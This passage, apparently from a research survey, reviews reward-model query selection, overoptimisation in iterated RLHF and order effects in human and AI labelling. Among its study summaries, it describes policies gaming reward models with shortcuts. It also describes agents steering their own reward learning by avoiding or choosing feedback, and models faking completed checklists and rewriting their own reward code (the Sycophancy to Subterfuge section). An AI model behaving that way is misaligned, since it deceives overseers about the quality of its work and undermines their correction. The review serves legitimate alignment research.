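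Oh and colleagues also suggest that modern language models need so little steering that the choice of pairs hardly matters. Lin and colleagues report that selection methods tend to perform more similarly on larger models. Neither paper tested this on models above 7 billion parameters, and Oh and colleagues note that much larger ones might behave differently.

### Questions about features the model confuses

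Uncertainty-based rules tend to skip questions that would correct a confident mistake, and this can affect the features a reward model learns. Suppose one candidate reward function predicts that A beats B with a probability of 90%, and another predicts 10%. If the two candidates are equally likely given the data so far, asking about A and B has an expected gain of 0.53 bits. If earlier data have put 99% probability on the first candidate, the expected gain is only 0.02 bits, even if that candidate is wrong. The same problem occurs with ensembles. If every reward model in an ensemble has learned to favour long answers, they will agree on the pairs that would expose the mistake.

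Choosing questions by disagreement works better when the models pick up different shortcuts. In the glass-of-water experiments, some runs rewarded reaching the goal and others rewarded calm water. An ensemble that included both kinds would disagree about a clip in which the agent stops away from the goal. But the pool must contain such a clip, and an agent that always stops at the goal won't produce one.

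Experimental design can find a useful question even when the model is confident. The reward model in the gradient starvation example had seen only pairs in which the better answer was two units longer. It ended with weights of 0.8 for quality and 1.6 for length. The table shows how much one more comparison would add to the determinant of F for this model, in arbitrary units, if the calculation includes the old pairs.

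| The better answer is | Predicted chance that it wins | P(1 − P) | Added to the determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| two units longer | 98% | 0.018 | 0 |
| equally long | 69% | 0.214 | 0.86 |
| two units shorter | 8% | 0.076 | 1.22 |

Another pair like the old ones adds nothing, because it can't separate quality from length. The pair in which quality and length conflict adds the most, although the model is almost sure of the outcome. Asking about the pair closest to a tie would also help here, since its answers are equally long. But the calculation only works if the network already represents quality as a separate feature. Shen and colleagues warn that their method depends on informative representations. If a network has barely learned to detect quality, its representations of these pairs would differ little except in length.

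In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) aim questions directly at features that earlier teaching neglected. In one simulated task, a robot arm carries a cup of coffee past a laptop and a person. The teacher gives ten demonstrations but ignores, for example, the distance from the person. The robot may then draw a false conclusion about that distance and waste its first questions correcting it.

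Their method starts with a diagnosis of the demonstrations. Features that vary in a way the teacher doesn't seem to control count as neglected, and a language model identifies objects that are irrelevant to the task, such as an apple on the table. The robot then edits its belief about the weights:

- For well-taught features, it keeps what it learned from the demonstrations.
- For neglected features, it discards what it learned and treats all weights as equally plausible.
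- For irrelevant features, it assumes weights close to zero.

The robot then uses ordinary information gain to choose its questions. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about the neglected features, so the most informative questions compare movements that differ in them. Over 20 combinations of task and neglected features, the robot's choices earned 13.0% more reward after five questions than with standard information gain, and 11.3% more after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in a task with two neglected features. A version that only discounted the irrelevant objects helped less, so much of the benefit came from discarding the misleading evidence about neglected features.

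If the robot wrongly labels a well-taught feature as neglected, it discards good information and needs extra questions to recover it. Merker and colleagues also assume a short list of known features and a reward that is a weighted sum of them, while a language reward model learns its own features, which may have no names.

They also tried telling people which feature the robot was unsure about. In a study with 12 participants and ten questions per task, this improved the learned reward, and it helped more when combined with the edited belief. This is a best-case result, because the robot was given the correct diagnosis. In simulation, when the teacher had neglected only one feature, the explanations helped for the first few questions but did harm later. People who judge a movement only by its distance from the person give the robot no information about how to weigh that distance against the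 laptop's safety.

A developer of language reward models could borrow the approach by listing suspected shortcuts, such as length or flattery, and reserving some questions for pairs where a shortcut favours the worse answer, even if the reward model is already confident about those pairs. Labellers would still have to judge the whole answer, so that the model also learns how much length should count. Shortcuts missing from the list would get no extra questions.

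## Whether the order of feedback changes reward hacking

A shortcut in a reward model, such as a preference for long answers, may do little harm while the model only ranks existing answers. Once a policy trains against the scores, it can find the shortcut and use it in almost every answer. Training order could change which shortcuts the reward model learns, and collection order affects whether people see an exploit before it has spread. The experiments are mostly about collection order, and most of them use a program in place of human labellers.

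### When the score rises and the quality falls

Overoptimisation occurs when further training raises the reward model's score but lowers the quality that the score is supposed to measure. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it with a gold reward model of 6 billion parameters standing in for people. They trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of its judgements, trained policies against those, and then scored the policies' answers with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and later fell. For reinforcement learning, this formula fitted the results well:

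gold score = d × (a − b · ln d), with d = √KL

Here KL is the policy's divergence from its starting point, and *a* and *b* are numbers fitted to each reward model. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.3, the gold score peaks at 3.1 when KL is about 106 and returns to zero at about 786. Larger reward models had a lower *b*, so their policies could train for longer before quality fell.

One pass through four times as much comparison data also raised the gold score substantially, but four passes through the original data gave the same score as one. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. These methods don't train a separate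 reward model, so reward hacking can occur without one.

Gao and colleagues also used the formula to predict the benefit of iterated RLHF. If k rounds each cover an equal share of the distance d, with a new reward model each time, the final gold score rises by

b × d × ln k

In the example, four rounds would raise the score at the old peak from 3.1 to 7.4. The prediction assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. The team did not test either assumption and expected the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds.

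### Four rounds of feedback

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the experiment in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They used a policy with 410 million parameters, main reward models with 70 million, and a gold reward model with 7 billion, which supplied the labels. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions. The researchers then trained a reward model on the labelled pairs for five passes, always starting from the same checkpoint, and trained a policy against it for 6,000 steps. They repeated most versions of the experiment with eight random seeds.

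In the first round, the policy's gold score collapsed, becoming negative beyond a KL divergence of about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original imitation-trained policy kept positive gold scores even at high divergence. The gap between the reward model's scores and the gold scores narrowed with each round. But the gains levelled off after three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after four.

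The team compared three ways of choosing the training data for the reward model. In all three, the policy restarted each time.

| Comparisons used | Number in round four | Result in round four |
|---|---|---|
| Newest round only | 1,000 | much better than round one |
| Equal samples from every round | 1,000 | slightly better than newest only |
| All rounds pooled | 4,000 | best, especially at a KL divergence of 50 to 200 |

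Pooling the comparisons from all rounds did best, but it also gave the reward model four times as many comparisons as the other two methods. The second method used the same mix of rounds as pooling, so the difference between them is probably an effect of quantity, as the results of Gao and colleagues would suggest. The first method used only the newest comparisons, but the same number as the second, and the results of the two differed only slightly, so including older comparisons made little difference by itself. This is a little surprising, because a restarted policy again produces the early kinds of answer, which the newest comparisons may no longer cover.

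The first row contains better evidence about collection order. The reward models in rounds one and four each trained on 1,000 comparisons, and both policies started from the same point. The main difference was which policy had written the answers, and only the first round's policy collapsed. This supports the view that questions should be drawn from the policy's current behaviour. So does the Pong agent that learned only from early questions and never learned to score. However, collecting the round-four comparisons required three earlier rounds of labelling.

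Wolf and colleagues also tried to carry over information by combining the reward models from different rounds. Averaging the models' scores or weights did no better than using the newest model. But with reward models of 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest one worked nearly as well as pooling the data.

### Damage that stayed in the policy

Restarting the policy every round throws away its earlier training, so the team tried continuing from the latest policy. This version overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover. Its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. A version that sampled comparisons the same way but restarted the policy improved every round.

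A compromise, which started each round partway between the previous round's starting and final weights, improved steadily on average. But it didn't fix the runs that had overoptimised badly, and it didn't fully match the results of restarting.

The team retrained the reward model from the same checkpoint every time, so its weights can't have carried this damage over, and primacy bias in the reward model is not the explanation. Wolf and colleagues point to the policy's falling entropy, meaning that its answers had become less varied. A policy that nearly always writes the same kind of answer rarely produces a better one for the new reward model to reinforce.

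The loss of variety could also have made the new comparisons less informative, as in the earlier example of padded answers. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from that of the damage in the policy's weights. Either way, early feedback had a lasting effect here even though no reward model kept learning from one round to the next.

These results make the formula for iterated RLHF look too optimistic. It describes a policy that continues from round to round, and that setup failed. When the policy restarts, the distances don't accumulate, so the formula doesn't apply. The experiments used small models and simulated labels, and larger policies might keep more of their variety.

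### Updating the reward model during policy training

A policy may find an exploit thousands of steps before the next round of labelling. Some newer methods shorten this delay by alternating updates to the reward model and the policy. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) describes one such system, with simulated human choices. Earlier online methods collapsed after a certain number of batches, even with new feedback. A small change to the policy's update rule prevented the collapse without lowering the learning rate.

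Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, update the reward model without new labels. Their method, SAVE, has the current policy write a group of answers to each prompt and compares each answer's score with the reward model's expected score for that prompt. It then trains the reward model to score the better answers above the expected score and the worse ones below it. The training follows an easy-to-hard curriculum, starting with only the answers that score far from the expected score and lowering the cutoff until all answers qualify.

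The table gives the average accuracy of a reward model with 3 billion parameters on six benchmarks, with Qwen3 4B as the policy.

| Reward model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 76.0% |
| More training on fixed preference data | 76.4% |
| SAVE with the policy frozen | 76.5% |
| SAVE without the curriculum | 76.6% |
| SAVE | 77.3% |

Answers from a changing policy were more useful than answers from a frozen one, but only by 0.8 points, and by 0.3 with a second policy. Removing the curriculum also changes how often the reward model trains on close comparisons, so the 0.7-point difference can't be attributed to order alone.

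A new policy trained against the finished reward model won 54.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, after correction for length. The policy trained alongside that reward model won 53.3%, and one trained with the original reward model won 51.7%. In the Atari experiments, new agents got no such benefit from finished reward models.

SAVE's results don't include a curve of reward against true quality, so they don't show whether the method delays overoptimisation. It may not, because if the reward model overrates padding, padded answers will score above expectations and SAVE will treat them as good examples. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) adapts the reward model using internal information from the policy. This could help it detect changes in the policy, but only outside judgements can show whether those changes are improvements.

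### Penalties for new exploits

Developers can also leave the reward model unchanged and subtract penalties from its score. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) penalizes answers whose internal representations are far from those of the starting policy's answers. This rule stays the same throughout training. *IR³* (2026) includes a version that increases the weight of its penalty when hacking exceeds a set ceiling.

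The penalties in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) change in content as well. Every five training steps, a language model reads 32 of the policy's recent answers and their scores. It looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage, and adds at most one new penalty to a list. A second language model checks every answer against the list, and the policy trains on

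reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties that apply

A penalty is removed from the list once sampled answers no longer trigger it. The feedback therefore follows the policy's behavior, and each correction comes only after a habit has appeared in several answers.

Baldo and colleagues tested this on a 35-billion-parameter policy in counselling and story writing. When they used the reward model alone, its score kept rising while results on separate benchmarks peaked and then fell. In counselling, the benchmark score fell from a peak of 3.69 to an average of 3.39 near the end of training. With the penalties, it peaked at 3.92 and was still 3.84 near the end. In story writing, the benchmark score fell from 58.9 to 56.0 without the penalties and from 62.1 to 60.8 with them.

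Some exploits were very simple. Without penalties, about 60% of counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". "Okay" spread in the same way under the new method until a penalty explicitly covered it.

To test whether the reward model could learn from these discoveries, the team built about 15,000 comparisons in which the preferred reply avoided all the listed habits and the rejected one had at least one of them. They added these to about 30,000 original comparisons, retrained the reward model and trained a new policy against it. The benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept climbing. The new exploits were mostly different from the old ones, which suggests that retraining corrected many of the specific habits but not the reward model's general vulnerability to exploits.

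Ordinary testing would not have revealed the improvement or the remaining problem, because the two reward models had almost the same accuracy, 78.5% and 78.6%. The way the team built the new comparisons may also have limited the improvement. Each preferred reply had to score in the top quarter under the original reward model, so flaws that this model rewarded and that weren't on the list could have been common among the preferred replies. Human labels might have caught more of these flaws.

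This experiment had only one round of retraining, so it doesn't contradict Wolf and colleagues, whose reward models improved over several rounds. But it shows why a single late batch of queries about known exploits may not be enough. The next policy will be trained against a different reward model, and may get high scores in ways that the batch doesn't cover.

### An agent that can steer its feedback

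In the experiments so far, the policy changes what people judge without planning to. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) consider an agent that takes into account how its actions will affect the reward function it learns. In their example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the first answer as a goal. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can get the goal that is easier to achieve, success as a banker, by asking the mother first.

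A learning process is *riggable* if the agent can change, on average, which reward function it ends up with. It is unriggable if

Σ P(history | policy) × (expected reward function after that history)

is the same for every policy, where the sum runs over all possible sequences of actions and observations. A stronger condition is that the process is *uninfluenceable*. The right reward function is then a fact about the world, and the agent's questions can only reveal it.

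If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable, because the child has a 50% chance of hearing "banker" whichever parent they ask. But when the parents disagree, the child's choice of whom to ask still decides the goal. If the parents always agree, that choice has no effect on the goal, so the process is uninfluenceable.

Armstrong and colleagues trained agents in a small grid world with money in one square, worth a reward of 10 to a banker, and a stethoscope in another, worth 1 to a doctor. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. An agent that asked nobody gave the two goals equal weight. They treated the mother's answer as correct and compared the ordinary agent with a "counterfactual" agent, whose goal was whatever the mother would have said if asked.

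| Parents' answers | What the ordinary agent does | Its own estimate of its reward | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | asks the mother, takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent | asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same | asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

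In the first row, the agent already knows what the mother will say, but it walks over to ask because only a spoken answer changes its goal. In the second row, the agent avoids both parents because either answer would leave it with the less rewarding goal.

The order of the questions matters here because the child ignores every answer after the first. A learner that gave equal weight to both parents' answers would remove the advantage of asking the mother first, but the child could still ask only the mother, or nobody. In iterated RLHF, the corresponding risk is that the policy keeps certain behaviour out of the clips people compare, or behaves differently when it expects a comparison.

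The counterfactual remedy defines the goal by the feedback people would have given under a fixed default policy, so the agent gains nothing by changing the actual feedback. This requires working out what people would have said. Armstrong and colleagues write that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Iterated RLHF relies on such modifications to correct mistakes, so a team can't remove all of the agent's influence on the learning process without losing the benefit of new feedback.

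### Whether foresight helps or harms

Standard RLHF gives a policy no direct reward for steering future versions of the reward model, because it trains only on the current scores. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that this short-sightedness is itself a cause of hacking. They calculate how a policy's answers would change the next reward model and add that effect to the policy's reward. In the simplest version, the added term is

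−(r − U) × (squared length of the gradient of r)

where r is the answer's current score and U is its true quality. The last factor measures how strongly training on the answer would change its own score. If an answer scores 5 but deserves 3, and this factor is 0.5, the term is −1. An underrated answer gets a bonus. The policy therefore avoids answers whose scores will fall once somebody judges them.

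This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who attribute manipulation to foresight, but the two groups study different kinds of feedback. Gauthier and colleagues assume that labels reflect the true quality of whatever the policy writes, so labeling an overrated answer always exposes it. In Armstrong and colleagues' example, the child can choose between parents who give different answers, or avoid getting an answer.

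Their full formula is also less reassuring than the simple one because it rewards an answer for raising the scores of the policy's outputs in general, whether or not those scores are accurate. The version they tested counts only an answer's effect on its own score, so the experiments don't show what a fully foresighted policy would do.

In a small simulation, standard training first moved towards the best action and then drifted away, while training with the extra term reached it. The reward model used only the latest 50 examples and received five new ones per round, so each example dropped out after ten rounds. In further tests, the drift was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true quality.

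The team also trained Llama 3.2 1B for 500 steps, with a language model as the labeller, and compared the resulting policies on 817 questions. The version with access to the labeller's true preferences won 63% of the decided comparisons against standard training. A more realistic version, which estimated the error from how the reward model's predictions had changed since its last update, won 55%, with 374 ties. This gain is small, and a one-sided test gave about a 3% probability of doing at least this well by chance.

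### Tasks that become easier to game

Earlier work varied the tasks used to train a policy rather than the comparisons used to train a reward model. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious forms of gaming. Early tasks rewarded agreeing with a user's political views, and a later one rewarded altering a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. In a final test without further training, the models occasionally rewrote the code that calculated their own reward. Training them to stop gaming the early tasks made this rarer but did not eliminate it.

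*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of later work, reports that shortcuts learned on seemingly harmless tasks can spread to deception and the gaming of oversight, and can survive later safety training. It also describes policies and the models that evaluate them adapting to each other until they share blind spots. If gaming can carry over from one task to another, it could also carry over from one reward model to the next, which would be another reason to restart the policy after a bad round.

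To test whether the order of the tasks matters, researchers would have to train on the same tasks in several orders and keep the amount of each one fixed. Carry-over from one task to another isn't enough evidence, since the same tasks in a shuffled order might teach the same habit.

### Changing only the order

None of these studies trains reward models on the same comparisons in different orders and then measures how soon their policies overoptimise. *Curriculum-RLAIF* comes closest. It reversed the order of its stages and got worse policies, but it compared only their final win rates. A lower win rate could mean that a policy hacked the reward model, or just that the policy learned less from it.

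There is a plausible way for training order to affect hacking. In the earlier length example, the order of the same 100 comparisons determined whether the weight for length ended at about +0.15 or +0.83. Suppose that each standard deviation of extra length adds this weight to an answer's reward, and that lengths initially follow a bell curve. The best policy under a KL penalty then lengthens its answers by an average of

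weight / β

standard deviations. With β at 0.5, this is 0.3 in the first case and 1.7 in the second. If people like longer answers only up to a point, the second policy is much more likely to go past it.

The experiment proposed earlier, which trains reward models on dated comparisons in chronological, reversed and random orders, could be extended to test this. Four rounds of data like those of Wolf and colleagues would be enough. Researchers would train a policy against each reward model from the same starting point and plot the policy's gold score against its KL divergence. Training order would matter for hacking if the peaks of the chronological and reversed curves differed in height or KL divergence by clearly more than the peaks of the random-order curves differed from one another.

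## Whether the order of questions changes people's answers

A person might choose the other answer in a pair if they judged that pair earlier, or straight after a different one. Training a reward model on the same comparisons in several orders doesn't capture this effect, because the labels stay fixed. Most of the evidence on the effect comes from surveys and from text and image labelling, and only a little comes from preference queries.

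A sequence of questions can alter the answers in several ways:

- *Contrast.* A curt email seems polite after a very rude one.
- *Anchoring.* The labeller starts from the last score they gave and adjusts it too little, so neighbouring scores end up too similar.
- *The gambler's fallacy.* After several "yes" answers in a row, the labeller feels that a "no" is due.
- *Practice and fatigue.* Labellers get better at the task, and later get tired of it.
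- *Constructed preferences.* A labeller with no settled view on how formal an email should be forms one while answering, based on whatever the earlier questions brought to mind.

### The influence of the previous item

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, tested whether a label depends on the one before it. They fitted

label = b₀ + b₁ × previous label + b₂ × expert's label

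The expert's label controls for the item's content, so b₁ should be zero if workers judge each item on its own. Anchoring makes b₁ positive, while contrast and the gambler's fallacy make it negative.

In one task, workers said which of two events happened first. Among workers who were at least 60% accurate, b₁ was −0.57 in a logistic version of the formula, so the odds of giving an answer were about 43% lower if the worker had given the same answer to the previous item. When workers rated translations on a 100-point scale, b₁ was positive but only 0.03 for good workers. It fell from 0.044 in the first third of the 100 sentences to 0.015 in the last third, so practice may weaken anchoring.

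Even this small effect could distort individual scores. A translation scored 0.18 standard deviations higher after a well-rated translation than after a poorly rated one. Averaging over 15 workers reduced the gap only to 0.12, because they all saw the sentences in the same order. Mathur and colleagues recommend a separate random order for each worker, which turns the bias into noise that averages out.

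*Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022) describes an experiment that covered all 120 orders of five items, with two workers for each order. Good and bad items got similar scores early in the sequence, and the scores spread out later. One explanation is that workers avoid extreme scores until they know what else is coming.

Earlier questions can change the standard that people apply to later ones. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) cites an experiment in which annotators found hate speech in 46.6% of tweets when that question came first, and in 39.3% when it followed a question about offensive language. An annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that they gave lower subjectivity scores after a run of highly subjective texts. These effects should be weaker in preference queries, which show both outputs at once, so the labeller doesn't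 have to remember a scale.

Order can also affect choices between options. Day, Bateman and colleagues (2012), in *Ordering effects and choice set awareness in repeat-response stated preference studies*, found robust order effects when people made a series of choices about their tap water. Showing people all the choices in advance changed these effects but didn't eliminate them.

### Asking the same question twice

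Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, repeated eight published conjoint surveys, in which respondents choose between two options, such as political candidates, each described by a list of features. After five choices, respondents saw the first pair again with the left and right options swapped.

On average, 77% of respondents gave the same answer when the question was repeated (73% to 81% across the eight surveys). Nobody reported noticing the repetition. In a separate survey about candidates, the figure was 79.5% after a week, so the longer gap did not visibly reduce consistency. The team found no evidence that one choice affected later ones.

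If a person picks their favoured option with probability p each time, independently, the two answers agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

If errors are independent, a 77% agreement rate between two answers to the same question implies that about 13% of the answers went against the respondent's own preference. The Bradley-Terry model also predicts inconsistency. If one option in a pair is chosen 73% of the time, two independent answers would agree only 61% of the time. A changed answer is therefore weak evidence of drift, which would make the changes lean in one direction.

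*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical device in research papers, includes a check for order effects. Two annotators labelled examples of the device as annoying or not, in random order, with 80 hidden repeats each. The first gave the same label on 61 repeats and the second on 67. The first changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it, and the second changed two to it and none away, so neither showed clear drift. However, the second annotator called 5.6% of the examples from 2026 papers annoying in one batch and 10.0% in another, labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch. With so few repeats, the check could easily have missed a shift as large as the one between batches.

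In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some labels don't reflect any preference, because people answer even when they have no opinion. They examined two datasets of human feedback on AI. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts, though it also changed whose views the data represented. They accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. If so, order effects should be strongest when the answers are close in quality, which happens more often as the policy improves.

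### Practice and fatigue

Drift is easiest to see when the questions have right answers. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examines people who each labelled 200 small images in sequence. One was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then got much worse. Another improved at first, stayed close to perfect, slipped in the second half and partly recovered. The researchers picked these examples because the drift was so clear, so the examples don't show how common drift is. Online survey respondents, however, can make 30 conjoint choices in a row with little sign of fatigue.

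Over a longer project, the effects of fatigue are hard to separate from those of scheduling. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labeled the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language. Their agreement fell from 92 in the first batch to 60 in the seventh, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Two of the students increasingly gave the same label several times in a row, which can be a sign of inattention.

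The timestamps suggested that agreement may also have fallen because the students labelled the same tweets further apart in time. Agreement was 98 on tweets that all three students labelled within a minute of one another, and 65 when their labels were more than a day apart. The labels were most spread out in the later batches, which coincided with deadlines and exam preparation. Speed didn't explain the decline, since the students sped up most between the first two batches, when agreement was stable. Tweet length made almost no difference. But the students may also have been more tired in the later batches, and the timestamps can't show whether tiredness or the time between labels mattered more.

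### Training the labellers

Instructions at the start of a project affect every later label, so randomising the order of the questions can't reveal the instructions' influence. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested how far they could steer people towards a particular rule for choosing. Participants compared short paths taken by a vehicle that loses one point per move, gains one per coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination.

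The *partial return* rule ranks paths by total score, while the *regret* rule ranks them by the quality of their decisions, measured by how little of the best achievable score those decisions gave up. For example, winning the lottery ranks above losing it under partial return, but buying a ticket is a mistake under regret.

The table compares each group with a control group. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, and the last column shows how often a reward function learned from the choices led to near-optimal driving.

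| Intervention | Target rule | Did choices fit the rule better? | Was the learned reward better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying each path's value under the rule | partial return | yes, p < 0.01 | yes |
| Displaying each path's value under the rule | regret | yes, p < 0.01 | yes |
| Training people in the rule | partial return | yes, p < 0.01 | no |
| Training people in the rule | regret | yes, p < 0.01 | yes |
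| Training, then judging a different game | partial return | yes, p < 0.01 | yes |
| Training, then judging a different game | regret | no | yes |
| Rewording the question | partial return | slightly, p < 0.05 | yes |
| Rewording the question | regret | slightly, not significant | yes |

The training effect was clear with only ten people per group, each judging 50 pairs. But the tests treated each answer as a separate observation, so they may overstate how certain the effect is. Replacing "Which path do you prefer?" with a question about immediate outcomes or good decision-making had a much weaker effect. In a version of the game with random events, one new wording moved choices significantly towards a rule it wasn't designed to promote.

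Training can also cause fatigue. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that people who had to learn to calculate regret and then learn a new game were worn out before they gave any preferences. These people reported more trouble focusing than those who had learned the simpler rule. The control group's choices also fitted the regret rule fairly well already, which left less room for training to improve the fit.

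In a chatbot project, changing the instructions in week three could shift all later labels, even if the labellers and the policy stay the same.

### Questions that are easy to answer

Asking easier questions, such as those that information gain selects, is another way to get more reliable labels. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) tested whether these questions lead to better answers and better behaviour than those that volume removal selects. In two simulated tasks, 15 people got 15 questions from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced each question.

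Participants preferred the behaviour the robot learned from the information-gain questions. Simulated users gave fewer wrong answers to these questions than to volume-removal questions, and slightly fewer than to random ones. Allowing "about equal" as an answer reduced mistakes further.

The robot can also subtract a penalty from the value of each question, and stop when no remaining question is worth asking. Bıyık and colleagues suggest that the penalty could depend on the time an answer takes or the number of similar questions the person has already answered. This would let the robot stop before the labeller gets too tired to answer well.

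Selecting questions by information gain puts particularly easy ones first. Errors may therefore become more common later even if the labeller remains just as reliable, and a team could wrongly attribute the increase to fatigue.

### Telling drift in labellers from effects in the reward model

Suppose attentive labellers choose the better of two replies 90% of the time, but answer a share ε of the questions at random. The better reply then wins a share

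(1 − ε) × 0.9 + ε / 2

of comparisons. If ε rises from 10% to 50% during the project, this share falls from 86% to 70%, and the best-fitting gap between the two rewards falls from 1.8 to 0.8. A reward model would learn less from the late batches, as if early training had damaged its ability to learn.

Fatigue could also make a curriculum look better than it is. If labellers judged the easy pairs first, they would judge the hard pairs least carefully. Training on the hard pairs last might then help only because it postpones those mistakes. Practice would instead make later comparisons more reliable, and a team could mistake that improvement for a benefit of asking about the current policy's outputs.

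Labellers' tastes can change as well. In the earlier length example, people stopped favouring longer answers because the policy's answers had become too long, but labellers who were tired of reading could have produced the same data. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesise, without presenting data to test this, that averaging does not remove such a shift if the same working conditions push many labellers in the same direction. They note that preference datasets often include timestamps but seldom record what labellers had seen before, how long they had worked or when they took breaks.

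The most useful check is to repeat some early pairs in the late batches, with the two outputs swapped. A team can also retrain on the same labels in a different order.

| What changed | Answers to the repeated early pairs | Reward model after shuffled training |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's outputs | about the same preferences | about the same |
| The labellers' tastes | a shift in one direction | about the same |
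| The labellers' attention | less consistent | about the same |
| The network's ability to learn | about the same preferences | clearly different |

Several hundred repeats may be necessary. If 77% of answers stay the same, 400 repeats yield about 92 changed answers. Without drift, about 46 of these would switch to the longer reply and 46 to the shorter one, and a split more uneven than 56 to 36 would be unusual. The check could therefore detect a shift of about 5 percentage points in how often people prefer the longer reply.

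Each labeller should also get their own random order within a sitting, so that the hard pairs don't all come at the end. With timestamps, researchers can then separate fatigue within a sitting from changes over several weeks. Randomisation can't remove every confound, because labellers can judge the late policy's answers only after it has generated them.

### AI judges

An AI judge that receives each pair in a new conversation has no memory of the previous pairs, so fatigue and comparisons with earlier pairs can't affect its labels. The labels don't depend on the order of the queries as long as the model and its instructions stay the same. Switching to a new version halfway through could change the labels, just as replacing all the human labellers could.

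Question order can also affect a judge's answers when it answers several questions in one prompt. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports a test in which language models scored business ventures on eight criteria. Changing the order of the criteria significantly changed GPT-4o's scores on all eight and GPT-5's on five.

AI judges can also favour an output because it appears first or second in a pair. This bias is separate from the effect of query order, since it can affect even the first pair a judge sees. Developers can reduce it by asking about each pair twice, with the outputs swapped, and averaging the results. Swapping doesn't remove the influence of earlier pairs in the same conversation. To remove that, developers need to start a new conversation for each query.
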